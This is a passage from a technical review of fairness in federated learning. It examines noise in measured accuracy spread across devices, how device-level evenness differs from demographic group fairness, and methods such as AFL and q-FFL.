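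Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out how much sampling error adds to the variance. They wrote about groups of people, such as age groups, but the same mathematics applies to devices. Let $\mu_k$ be the model's true accuracy on device $k$, meaning the share it would get right with unlimited examples from that device. The measured accuracy $a_k$ equals $\mu_k$ on average and has sampling variance $\sigma_k^2$. The derivation assumes that measurement errors are independent across devices, and it uses the variance formula that divides by $m-1$.

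1. The sum of squared distances from the mean can be rewritten as $\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2 = \sum_k a_k^2 - m\bar a^2$.
2. The expected value of a square is the square of the expected value plus the variance, so $E[a_k^2] = \mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2$.
3. For the same reason, $E[\bar a^2] = \bar\mu^2 + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$.
4. Substituting both into the first line gives $\sum_k(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 + \frac{m-1}{m}\sum_k\sigma_k^2$.
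5. Dividing by $m-1$ gives the result:

$$E[V_{\text{measured}}] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2$$

The expected measured variance is the true variance plus the average sampling variance. Adding devices doesn't reduce the second term, because it is an average over devices. Only testing on more examples per device does.

If device $k$ has $t_k$ independent test examples, then $\sigma_k^2 = \mu_k(1-\mu_k)/t_k$. If every device has a true accuracy of 80% and 20 test examples, this is $0.8 \times 0.2 / 20 = 0.008$, or 80 squared percentage points. The measured standard deviation across devices would then be about 9 points, even though the true accuracies are equal. Over a large number of such devices, measured accuracy would average about 63% on the worst tenth and 94% on the best tenth.

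Lum and colleagues also tested five other measures in simulations, including the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy and the average distance from the mean, and all of them exaggerated the true differences. They divided 5,000 test examples equally among 5 to 150 groups, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer examples. At 80% accuracy, for instance, the sampling variance is 1.6 squared points with five groups and about 48 with 150. A dataset will therefore look less fair if researchers split the same test data among more devices.

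Some gaps are too large for noise alone to explain. If the handwriting model that Iacob and colleagues trained had been equally accurate for all 350 writers, chance would have produced a worst-10% accuracy of roughly 60%. The measured figure was 35.7%, so the model really was much less accurate for some writers.

### Correcting for the noise

The formula suggests a correction, which is to estimate the average sampling variance and subtract it:

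$$\hat V = V_{\text{measured}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{t_k}$$

Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran. Researchers have long used the same approach to judge how much results really differ between medical or social studies. In simulations with 100 groups averaging 50 examples each, the corrected estimates centred on the true variance, whether or not the groups truly differed.

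The correction above subtracts slightly too little when test sets are very small. In the case with 20 test examples per device, it removes 76 squared points on average instead of 80. Dividing by $t_k - 1$ instead of $t_k$ fixes this, but each device then needs at least two test examples.

The correction has other limits:

- It works only on average. In a particular experiment the result can be negative, and researchers then usually report zero.
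- It gives no information about individual devices. A device with 50% accuracy on 20 examples may be unlucky or may really have poor service, and the corrected variance doesn't help to tell which.
- The formula for $\sigma_k^2$ assumes independent test examples. Consecutive sensor readings or characters from the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together, so the true noise is larger than the formula gives.
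- It applies to the variance, and one can use the corrected variance in Jain's index. Lum and colleagues found no equally simple correction for measures that depend on the highest or lowest accuracy.
- For other scores, such as F1, one needs a different estimate of the sampling variance.

An error margin for the corrected variance is also hard to estimate. A common technique, the bootstrap, repeatedly redraws each device's test examples at random from those it already has, recalculates the corrected variance each time, and takes the interval that contains 95% of the results. Redrawing adds a second round of sampling noise, so the sampling variance nearly doubles. When Lum and colleagues simulated groups with identical true accuracy, the intervals for the ordinary corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. When the groups differed, the intervals contained the true value in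 only 60% to 68% of simulations. Subtracting both rounds of noise raised this to between 93% and 99.7%.

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different age and racial groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite difference between groups, but after the double correction the intervals included zero, meaning there may have been no difference.

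Repeating the measurement on the same test examples doesn't reveal this noise. Kasthuri Arachchige and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.0278 to 0.0280 for the variance mentioned above, calculated over a few neighbouring training rounds. This very narrow interval reflects how much the variance changes from round to round, but not how much it would change with different test examples.

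### How noisy the q-FFL variances are

Li and colleagues used only 10% of each device's data for the final test. Their appendix gives the average amount of data per device, so the noise in their reported variances can be estimated. Each estimate in the table is the average of $a_k(1-a_k)$ over devices, divided by $t-1$, where $t$ is the average number of test examples per device. The numerator equals $\bar a(1-\bar a) - V$, so it can be calculated from the published mean $\bar a$ and variance $V$. In the last two columns, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for q-FFL.

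| Dataset | Devices | Test examples per device | Reported variance | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 190 | 291 / 48 | 5 / 6 |
| Synthetic | 100 | 13 | 724 / 472 | 88 / 114 |
| Tweets (Sent140) | 1,101 | 5 | 697 / 509 | 370 / 402 |
| Shakespeare | 31 | 375 | 82 / 54 | 6 / 6 |

These figures are probably too low, because they are calculated as if all devices had the same amount of data. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of test examples, so small devices raise the average noise more than large devices lower it.

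The vehicle result is the most reliable. Noise explains very little of the variance of 291. The fall to 48 must also be almost entirely real, unless the readings from each sensor are very strongly related. Most of the measured spread on the synthetic data is also real.

In the tweet dataset, the average account had 53 tweets, of which about five were test examples, so a typical account's measured accuracy could only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. At least half of the variance in accuracy across accounts is probably noise under ordinary training, and about four fifths under q-FFL. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 100% on the best tenth of accounts. But if the model's true accuracy had been 65% on every account, about 12% of accounts would have had all five test examples right, and the worst tenth would have had an accuracy of about 28%. The reported accuracy for the worst tenth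 was 15.9% under ordinary training and 23.0% under q-FFL, so there was probably some real inequality, but much less than the raw spread.

The training data supports this reading. Each account had about eight times as many training examples as test examples, and the variance of training accuracy was only 278 for ordinary training and 143 for q-FFL. The comparison is imperfect because the model had been trained on those examples.

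The table is less reliable for Shakespeare. The standard deviation of the amount of data per role is nearly twice the mean, so a few very long roles raise the average and most roles are much shorter. A role with 500 examples would have 50 for testing and a sampling variance of about 47 squared points, more than half of the reported variance of 82. We can't tell how much of the reported variance is noise without knowing how much data each role has.

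Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the true variance was zero. They generated synthetic data from the same distribution on 100 devices, so any model would have the same true accuracy on all of them. The measured variance was 85, with an average accuracy of 89.2% and a worst-10% accuracy of 70.9%. If these devices had about 13 test examples each, like those in the main synthetic dataset, the formula gives a variance of about 75. q-FFL did not reduce the measured variance (it was 88), as expected when there is no real inequality to reduce.

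### Comparing two models on the same test data

Noise matters less when researchers compare two models on the same test examples. If the models have similar accuracy, sampling variance adds about the same amount to both measured variances, so most of it cancels in the difference between them. Chance differences in test difficulty also partly cancel, because both models tend to do worse on a device that happens to have unusually hard examples.

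On the tweets, the measured variance fell by 188 squared points with q-FFL, and subtracting the estimated noise from each figure gives a similar fall of about 220. The percentages are much less stable. The measured variance fell by 27%, while the corrected variance fell by 67%, from about 327 to 107. If uneven account sizes made the noise equivalent to that from four test examples per account instead of five, the corrected variance under q-FFL would be negative. The evidence that q-FFL reduced the spread on this dataset is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

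The cancellation is weaker when the models differ greatly in accuracy, because sampling variance scales with $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is largest at 50%. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, AFL's lowest average was 5.64%, against 18.33% for the best method in the same setting. Irshaid and colleagues used the same test data for all methods, so AFL's sampling variance there was about a third of the best method's, and this lower noise explains part of AFL's low standard deviation.

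Li and colleagues split the data at random five times and averaged the five variances. Each variance contains the full amount of sampling noise, so the average does too. Averaging each device's accuracy over the five splits before taking the variance would have removed some of that noise.

### Measuring the spread without seeing individual accuracies

A server can calculate the variance without learning any one device's accuracy. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

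$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k^2 - \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\right)^2$$

Each device can send $a_k$ and $a_k^2$ through the same kind of cryptography that hides individual model updates, so the server sees only the two totals. For model A the totals are 400 and 33,250, which give a variance of $6650 - 6400 = 250$. The server can also compute Jain's index and the cosine measure from these totals. If each device also sends $a_k(1-a_k)/(t_k-1)$, the server can correct the variance for noise.

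Worst-10% accuracy requires more information than the two totals. Models C and D above have the same totals, 800 and 65,440, but their worst-10% accuracies are 44% and 68%. The totals set a lower limit, since the mean over the worst tenth of devices can't be more than three standard deviations below the overall mean. For models C and D this limit is $80 - 3 \times 12 = 44$, which C reaches. To get a closer estimate, the server could ask each device which of, say, twenty accuracy bands it falls into and add up the answers. This still hides individual devices in a large network but reveals more about the distribution than the two totals do.

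Totals protect privacy only when they cover many devices. In a federation of two hospitals, the sum and the sum of squares of the accuracies are enough to work out both values, and each hospital can tell which one is the other's. In a phone network, the main difficulty is that the totals include only phones that are available and have labelled examples to spare for testing. Phones that rarely take part in training may also be missing from the measurement.

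## How does an even spread across devices differ from protecting a protected attribute?

Even accuracy across devices and fairness between groups of people are different goals. A model can be equally accurate on every device and still work much worse for women than for men, or be equally accurate for women and men and still fail on half the devices. The two goals coincide only under conditions that real networks often don't meet.

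Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns groups of people. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, for which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Group fairness requires a model's errors or decisions to be similar across the groups defined by that attribute.

### Three definitions of group fairness

Suppose a lending model assesses 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would repay. In group A it approves 45 of the 50 who would repay and 5 of the 50 who wouldn't. In group B it approves 18 of the 20 who would repay and 8 of the 80 who wouldn't.

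| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | Share of people the model gets right | 90% | 90% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of those who would repay that the model approves | 90% | 90% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants that the model approves | 50% | 26% |

If $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $G$ the person's group, the three quantities are $P(\hat Y = Y \mid G)$, $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G)$ and $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G)$. This model satisfies accuracy parity and equal opportunity but not demographic parity. It also satisfies equalized odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity, because it wrongly approves 10% of the people in each group who wouldn't repay.

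Researchers also measure violations in different ways. *AFed* (2025) uses the difference between two groups' approval rates, which is 24 points here. *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares each group's approval rate with the whole population's, which is 38%, so the same model would score 12 points.

### How evenness across devices compares

| | Evenness across devices | Group fairness |
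|---|---|---|
| Whose outcomes researchers compare | Devices, whoever uses them | Groups of people, wherever their data is |
| What the server must know | Accuracy or loss on each device, or totals of these | Accuracy or decisions for each protected group |
| Is exact equality the aim? | No, only less spread at a similar average | Usually, though often with a tolerance |
| The wrong it addresses | Poor service to some participants | Discrimination against a group |

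Mathematically, a device's number can serve as the protected attribute. *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (2021) lists equal performance across clients alongside demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and develops a training rule for each of the four from the same formulation. But the comparison has a different meaning, because belonging to "device 17" doesn't give anyone a moral claim like the claim not to suffer discrimination for their race.

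The two kinds of fairness differ only in degree in how strictly they require equality. Li and colleagues don't aim for identical accuracy across devices, and work on group fairness often relaxes equality too. Su and colleagues, for example, allow each group to differ from the population by up to a chosen tolerance.

Poor service and discrimination can also overlap. In *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, Juarez and Korolova (2022) give the example of a voice assistant that more often mistakes one group's ordinary speech for its wake word. This would be worse than an inconvenience, because the assistant would record more of that group's private conversations and send them to the company.

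Li and colleagues describe their definition as finer-grained than group definitions such as accuracy parity. They add that when devices fall naturally into groups with particular attributes, the definition is a relaxed form of accuracy parity, because the goal is similar rather than identical accuracy.

"Finer-grained" suggests that evenness across devices guarantees evenness across groups, as equal incomes in every household would guarantee equal average incomes in every city. This is true if each device belongs wholly to one group. Suppose a share $s$ of the devices belongs to group B and the rest to group A, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two groups' average accuracies, counting each device equally. The variance across devices then splits into two parts:

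$$V = V_{\text{within groups}} + s(1-s)\,\Delta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\Delta| \le \frac{\sqrt{V}}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}.$$

If accuracy has zero variance across devices, the gap between groups must be zero. But a small variance guarantees little for a small group, even when every device has a single owner. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap can reach 10 points if the groups are equally large, about 17 points if the smaller group has 10% of the devices, and about 50 points if it has 1%.

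When members of different groups share a device, the guarantee disappears altogether.

### Two counterexamples

Both examples below have two devices with equal amounts of data. In the first, each device's data is 80% from group A and 20% from group B. In the second, each group's data is split equally between the devices.

| | Accuracy on device 1 | Accuracy on device 2 | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
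| Example 1: group A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Example 1: group B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Example 1: everyone | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Example 2: group A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Example 2: group B | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Example 2: everyone | 90% | 60% | 75% |

In example 1, each device's accuracy is $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%$. The spread across devices is zero, so every measure of evenness gives a perfect score, even though accuracy differs by 40 percentage points between the groups. Adding devices with the same mix of groups changes neither the spread nor the gap.

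Training for evenness doesn't help either. If each device holds the same mix of data, any given model has the same loss on every device. q-FFL then has no high-loss device to weight more heavily, so its best model is the same as the one for ordinary training.

More generally, let $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ be the model's accuracies for the two groups, the same on every device, and let $\pi_k$ be group A's share of the data on device $k$. Then $a_k = \pi_k\alpha_A + (1-\pi_k)\alpha_B$, and the standard deviation across devices is

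$$\text{sd}(a_k) = |\alpha_A - \alpha_B| \times \text{sd}(\pi_k).$$

A gap in accuracy between groups therefore affects the spread across devices only to the extent that the devices' mixes of groups differ. Researchers often simulate devices whose mixes hardly differ. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) divides a US census dataset, Adult, among five clients, and women make up between 32.1% and 33.0% of the people at each. If a model were 40 points less accurate for women than for men at every client, the clients' accuracies would still differ by less than 0.4 points.

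In example 2, the groups have equal accuracy, but the devices are 30 points apart, with a variance of 225 squared points. The cause might be a poor camera on the second device. The model would pass a test of group fairness, yet everyone who depends on that device gets worse service. Li and colleagues want to fix this kind of problem.

### When the worst device and the worst group coincide

In *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) worked out when protecting the worst-off device also protects the worst-off group. Their lemma concerns minimax fairness, which minimizes the highest loss. AFL applies minimax fairness to devices.

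The lemma assumes that a group's data has the same distribution on every device. Let $r_a$ be the model's expected loss for group $a$, and $p(a \mid k)$ that group's share of the data on device $k$.

1. The loss on a device is the average of the group losses, weighted by the device's mix: $F_k = \sum_a p(a \mid k)\, r_a$.
2. Minimising the highest device loss is like playing against an opponent who chooses nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$, adding up to one, to make the total $\sum_k \lambda_k F_k$ as large as possible. The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the worst device.
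3. Substituting step 1 into this total gives $\sum_a \mu_a r_a$, where $\mu_a = \sum_k p(a \mid k)\,\lambda_k$. By weighting devices, the opponent indirectly weights groups.
4. In the group version of the game, the opponent can choose any group weights. In the device version, only weights that some mixture of the devices can produce are possible.
5. If those possible weights include the ones that the opponent would choose in the group version, the model that is minimax fair across devices is also minimax fair across groups.

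(Step 5 also needs the best model for those weights to be unique. Otherwise training could settle on another model with the same weighted loss and a worse result for one group.)

In example 1, every device is 80% group A, so group B gets 20% of the weight however AFL weights the devices. If the mixes instead ranged from 20% to 60% group B, AFL could give group B up to 60%. That might still be too little, because minimax fairness sometimes requires giving nearly all the weight to the worst-off group.

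Minimising the highest device loss is the same as minimising the highest group loss when each group has at least one device made up only of its members. A mixed device's loss is an average of group losses, so it can't be higher than the worst group's loss. The device with only the worst group's members has exactly that loss. The highest device loss therefore equals the highest group loss for every possible model.

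A phone usually has one owner and so holds data from one group, but phones often violate the assumption that a group's data looks alike on every device. Two women of the same age and race can type very differently. Suppose three phones in group A have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and three phones in group B each have a loss of 0.5. The phone with the highest loss is in group A, but group B has the higher average loss, at 0.5 against 0.4. AFL would concentrate on the one unusual phone in group A, even if that somewhat raised group B's losses. The assumption is more plausible for hospitals that serve similar patients with similar equipment, but those hospitals may also have similar mixes of groups among their patients, which limits what AFL can do for any one group.

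The lemma also concerns only the highest loss, so it doesn't show that a smaller variance across devices makes groups more equal. A minimax model can still have very different losses for each group if one group's data is harder to predict.

### Experiments on the lemma

Papadaki and colleagues tested the lemma on five datasets, each divided among 40 simulated devices. In one arrangement every device held the same mix of groups, in another each held a single group, and in a third each held some of the groups. They compared FedAvg, AFL and q-FFL with their own method, FedMinMax, which minimises the highest group loss directly and requires each device to report its loss for each group. The table gives the loss of the worst-off group in some of these tests, averaged over three runs. Lower is better, and losses aren't comparable between datasets.

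| Data and groups | Groups on each device | FedAvg | AFL | q-FFL | FedMinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two groups | Both | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.478 | 0.451 |
| Synthetic, two groups | One | 0.483 | 0.451 | 0.468 | 0.451 |
| Adult, sex and income | All four | 1.121 | 1.096 | 1.100 | 0.453 |
| Adult, sex and income | Only men or only women | 1.226 | 1.285 | 1.239 | 0.452 |
| Adult, sex and income | One | 1.230 | 0.452 | 1.117 | 0.453 |
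| US employment, nine races | All nine | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.545 |
| US employment, nine races | One | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.571 | 0.546 |

AFL matches FedMinMax when each device holds one group, as the lemma predicts. When every device has the same mix of groups, AFL does little better than FedAvg. In the synthetic test with both groups on every device, AFL's device weights gave the worse-off group 52.8% of the influence on the model, while FedMinMax gave it 99.9%.

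The synthetic test also shows how minimax fairness differs from equality. One group's answers were much noisier by design, so even the best possible model would have a loss of about 0.45 on that group. FedMinMax reached that limit, but the other group's loss was 0.31.

The test with separate devices for men and women is the clearest sign that evening out accuracy across devices can harm a group. High-earning women had the highest loss of any group, and their loss was higher under AFL (1.285) than under FedAvg (1.226). Most women in the data had low incomes, which the model predicted well, so the average loss was about 0.2 on the women's devices and about 0.4 on the men's. AFL therefore gave more weight to the men's devices, even though the worst-off group was on the women's.

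These results are weaker evidence about discrimination than they seem, however. The Adult groups combine sex with income, which is what the model has to predict, so everyone in a group has the same correct answer. Much of the gap between groups then comes from the model's difficulty with a rare answer. On two image datasets, the groups were the classes of object. The employment data with nine races is closest to an ordinary demographic comparison, and the choice of method mattered little there. With mixed devices, the worst-off race had a loss between 0.545 and 0.556 under all four methods.

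Some methods try to protect devices and groups together. *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning* (2021) proposes a single objective that sets an upper limit on unfairness for both. Papadaki and colleagues tested a related idea by giving each group on each device its own weight. On CIFAR-10, with 40 devices that each held the same mix of photographs, the worst group's loss was 0.381, compared with 0.351 when they pooled each group across devices. With ten devices, the losses were 0.358 and 0.352. Dividing the data by both group and device leaves few examples in each cell, which probably explains why the method did worse with more devices.

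### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few studies directly test how evening out accuracy across devices affects demographic groups. *FedTilt* (2025) comes close by measuring, on three image datasets, how evenly a model performs across clients and within each client's data. On two of the datasets, stronger settings improved both kinds of evenness as well as accuracy, and the paper concludes that the two kinds often reinforce each other. But the method has parameters for both levels, so the results don't show the effect of evening out clients alone. Image classes are also a poor substitute for demographic groups.

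*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses demographic data, including US income records, to study Rashomon sets, which are collections of models that perform almost equally well overall. The researchers drew 50 models from each set and measured their accuracy and demographic disparity (how differently they treat groups) on five clients. The models' results varied more on some clients than on others. This suggests that a developer can learn little from near-equal overall performance about how a model treats groups at a particular client. The experiment doesn't test a method for evening out accuracy across devices.

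*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared models that 25 centres trained alone with models they trained together and adapted to each centre. Twenty-four centres improved with the joint models, performance varied less between regions of England, and centres with weaker models of their own gained most (a correlation of −0.74). Some of that correlation may be an artefact, because the gain is the new score minus the old one, so a centre whose old score was low by chance will appear to gain more. Because the comparison is geographic, it doesn't show whether the gap between, say, Black and white patients at any centre grew or shrank.

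### What a device stands for

The moral importance of even accuracy across devices depends on whom each device represents. A phone usually represents one person, while a hospital represents thousands of patients who have no part in running the federation. A shared tablet represents a household, and good results for the parents can hide poor results for a child.

The boundaries between clients can also be fairly arbitrary. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) trained models to predict in-hospital deaths in two federations. In one, the clients were 49 whole hospitals. In the other, they were 12 care units of a single hospital, ranging from one with 875 patient stays to the emergency department with 374,252, or 78.7% of the total. An unweighted variance across the units would count the smallest as much as the emergency department.

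In one variant, Tertulino and colleagues split the emergency department at random into four clients. Such a split can change the measured spread without changing any patient's care. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time in the emergency department and 80% of the time in each of the other eleven units. Splitting the department would raise the variance in accuracy across clients from about 7.6 to about 19.6 squared percentage points, because four of 15 clients would score 90% instead of one of 12, but accuracy for men and women would stay the same.

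The boundaries between clients affect group fairness too. Suppose one bank approves 80% of its applicants in both groups and another approves 20% in both, so each bank satisfies demographic parity. If 80% of the first bank's applicants belong to group A, 80% of the second's belong to group B, and the banks are equally large, the federation as a whole approves 68% of group A and 32% of group B. *pFedFair* (2025) notes that parity at each client and parity across the federation can diverge in this way, and aims for parity at each client. A regulator concerned with access to credit nationwide might instead choose parity across the federation.

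*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that unequal performance between hospitals is unfair to both the hospitals and their patients, who may contribute equally but benefit less. That is a good reason to compare hospitals, but we still need to compare patients within each hospital.

### The cost of not knowing who the users are

A major practical advantage of evenness across devices is that nobody has to disclose a protected attribute. Németh, Lozano and colleagues explain in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) that to guarantee group fairness, the server would have to collect the model's performance for each protected group. But only the clients hold these attributes, and the privacy goals that motivate federated learning discourage sharing them. A phone may not even have a record of its owner's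 race. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues regard measuring and correcting unfairness without such data as an important open problem.

Because of the same lack of data, an operator who measures only each device's accuracy can't detect discrimination. In example 1, the server could know every device's accuracy exactly and still not detect the 40-point gap.

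Juarez and Korolova propose a compromise for phones, in which the server estimates the gap between groups without reliably learning which group any owner belongs to.

1. Each phone tests the model on some of its owner's data.
2. The phone reports its owner's group, but with a known probability it deliberately gives a wrong one. An owner can therefore always deny belonging to the reported group.
3. The phone adds random noise to its accuracy figure. If it gave the wrong group, it first replaces the figure with zero, so that the owner's real accuracy doesn't affect the other group's average.
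4. The server averages the reports for each group and corrects for the known probabilities.

A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the privacy protection, and smaller values are stricter. At $\varepsilon = 1.86$ with two groups, a phone reports the true group about 87% of the time. Juarez and Korolova show that 10 million phones are enough to keep the error below one percentage point with 99% probability. At the same setting, 100,000 phones guarantee only that the error stays below ten points. These guarantees are conservative, so real errors should be smaller.

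Ten million phones is realistic for a large company, since Google had 35.5 million available when it trained its Japanese keyboard model. The method is much less accurate for groups that make up under 1% of the phones, and low variance across devices also protects those groups least. The method also depends on owners' willingness to state their group.

Hospitals, by contrast, often record patients' age and sex, and sometimes race, so each can calculate its own results for each group. Tertulino and colleagues, for example, planned comparisons by client as well as by sex, age and race. A lack of data is therefore often a weak reason for a federation of hospitals to report only the spread in accuracy across hospitals.

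### "Fairness for Whom?"

The full title of the 2025 review by Taik and colleagues ends with the question "Fairness for Whom?", and the review criticises much of the field for not answering it. The review identifies five recurring problems:

- Researchers define fairness between a server and its clients without saying which people they want to protect, or from what harm.
- They test their methods on artificial clients that have little to do with the applications they use as motivation.
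- Some definitions protect the system against participants who contribute little, even when those participants lack resources or hold unusual data.
- Most methods intervene at one or two stages, such as selecting clients or combining their updates, although harm can begin with the choice of task or starting model.
- Researchers usually pursue one kind of fairness at a time, although several may matter in the same application.

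The first and last of these apply most directly to evenness across devices. Taik and colleagues give the example of banks that train a shared model to detect fraud. The banks may want it to work equally well for each of them, while their customers need it to work equally well across demographic groups. A model that works equally well for every bank can still work worse for some demographic groups, and the customers whose payments it wrongly blocks aren't participants in the federation. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) similarly argues that q-FFL and AFL reduce differences between clients but fail to address discrimination against demographic groups.

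The device-level measure has several good defenses. Li and colleagues explicitly contrast it with protecting a specific attribute, and they never presented it as a test for discrimination. Where each phone has one owner, it compares people directly, without requiring researchers to decide in advance which groups matter. It can reveal low accuracy for people with an unusual dialect or a rare handset, who may not belong to any protected group. It also works where nobody could reasonably collect sensitive data. The review critiques how researchers frame and test their methods, so it doesn't show that evening out accuracy across devices has harmed any group in practice.

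These replies are fairly convincing for keyboards and similar phone features, provided the operator doesn't present low variance in accuracy across devices as evidence of equal treatment by race or sex. They are much weaker for hospitals and banks, where each device's accuracy is an average over the people the model affects. Yet Taik and colleagues found that papers on even performance cite healthcare more often than any other application as motivation.

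## Can the training objective be changed to even out accuracy?

A developer can narrow the spread in losses by giving devices with high loss more weight during training. The average training loss then stays the same or rises. How much the spread in test accuracy falls depends heavily on the data. Two methods from 2019 take this approach. AFL minimizes the loss under the worst possible weighting of the devices, while q-FFL has a setting, $q$, that gradually shifts the objective from the average loss toward the loss of the worst-off device.

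### AFL as a game

In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) point out that the average over the training data may not represent the people who will use the model, because availability affects which phones take part. They imagine a developer whose data comes mostly from expensive phones, 70% of them owned by engineers and other technical users. The model will mostly run on cheaper phones, where technical users are 5% of owners.

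Since nobody knows the right weights in such a case, AFL looks for the model that does best under the worst weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

This is the same game as in the lemma of Papadaki and colleagues. Mohri and colleagues call the opponent who chooses the weights $\lambda_k$ "nature", and the player who chooses $w$ the learner. Nature can put all the weight on the device with the highest loss, so the learner has to minimise the highest loss.

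In the 90/10 example, ninety devices have a loss of $w^2$ and ten have a loss of $(1-w)^2$. Let $\lambda$ be the combined weight of the ten. The learner's best reply is $w = \lambda$, which gives a weighted loss of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Nature therefore chooses $\lambda = 0.5$, which maximizes this loss. The learner replies with $w = 0.5$, every device has a loss of 0.25, and neither player can gain by changing its choice.

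To find this point, the algorithm alternates small steps by the two players:

1. The server combines the devices' gradients using the current weights and moves $w$ in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.
2. It adds $\gamma F_k(w)$ to each weight $\lambda_k$, where $\gamma$ is a step size. The loss itself is the right amount to add because it is the derivative of the total with respect to $\lambda_k$.
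3. It replaces the new weights with the nearest set that is nonnegative and adds up to one.
4. After the last round, it outputs the average of all the values of $w$ along the way.

Suppose the example starts at $w = 0.1$, with a weight of 0.01 on every device and $\gamma = 0.01$. Step 2 raises the weight to 0.0181 on each of the ten devices and to 0.0101 on each of the other ninety, and step 3 subtracts 0.0009 from all of them. The ten devices' combined weight rises from 10% to 17.2%. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues proved that the expected distance from the best achievable result shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

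AFL works less well when devices have little data. Mohri and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new data. It includes a term that grows with $\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2/n_k}$, where $\lambda_k$ is the weight on device $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of examples on it. With 100 devices of 100 examples each, equal weights make the sum 1/10,000, the same as for a single pool of 10,000 examples. If all the weight goes to one device, the sum is 1/100, and the model may fit the quirks of that device's 100 examples.

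For this reason they recommend treating each group of similar devices, such as phones set to the same language, as one unit. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) groups devices this way because a typical phone has only a few hundred examples. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still uses the idea of unknown weights, modeling the true population as a mixture of clients in unknown proportions.

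The original AFL experiments used only two or three large groups, or domains. Perplexity is better when lower.

| Data and measure | Group | Standard training | AFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, accuracy | Everyone | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| US census, accuracy | People with doctorates | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Clothing images, accuracy | All three classes | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Clothing images, accuracy | Shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% |
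| Text, perplexity | Everything | 68.2 | 80.0 |
| Text, perplexity | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Text, perplexity | Film dialogue | 62.5 | 78.5 |

AFL raised accuracy for the worst-off group in all three tests. On the census data, people with doctorates made up 413 of 32,561 training examples, and AFL raised their accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points. These experiments provide little evidence about how AFL would perform on networks with thousands of phones. Noise in small datasets may partly explain AFL's low accuracy when Irshaid and colleagues tried it on 100 simulated devices.

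### Alpha-fairness in communication networks

The formula behind q-FFL comes from work on how internet connections should share capacity. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, proposed choosing the transmission rates that maximise the sum of the users' utilities, where a user with rate $x$ has utility

$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad U_1(x) = \ln x.$$

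Economists call nearly the same function isoelastic utility, as *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) notes. Its derivative, $x^{-\alpha}$, is the value of a little extra capacity to a user who already has $x$. At $\alpha = 0$, extra capacity is equally valuable to everyone. At $\alpha = 1$ it is twice as valuable to a user with half as much capacity, and at $\alpha = 2$ four times as valuable. For any $\alpha$ above zero, moving a small amount from a better-off user to a worse-off one therefore raises total utility. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) identifies this as the Pigou–Dalton condition, a standard test for measures of inequality.

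Mo and Walrand illustrate the choice with a network of two links and three users. User 1 sends data across both links, while users 2 and 3 use one link each. If each link has a capacity of 1 and user 1 gets $x$, the others get $1-x$ each and the total is $2-x$. The best rate for user 1 is $x = 1/(1+2^{1/\alpha})$.

| $\alpha$ | User 1 | Users 2 and 3, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
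| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
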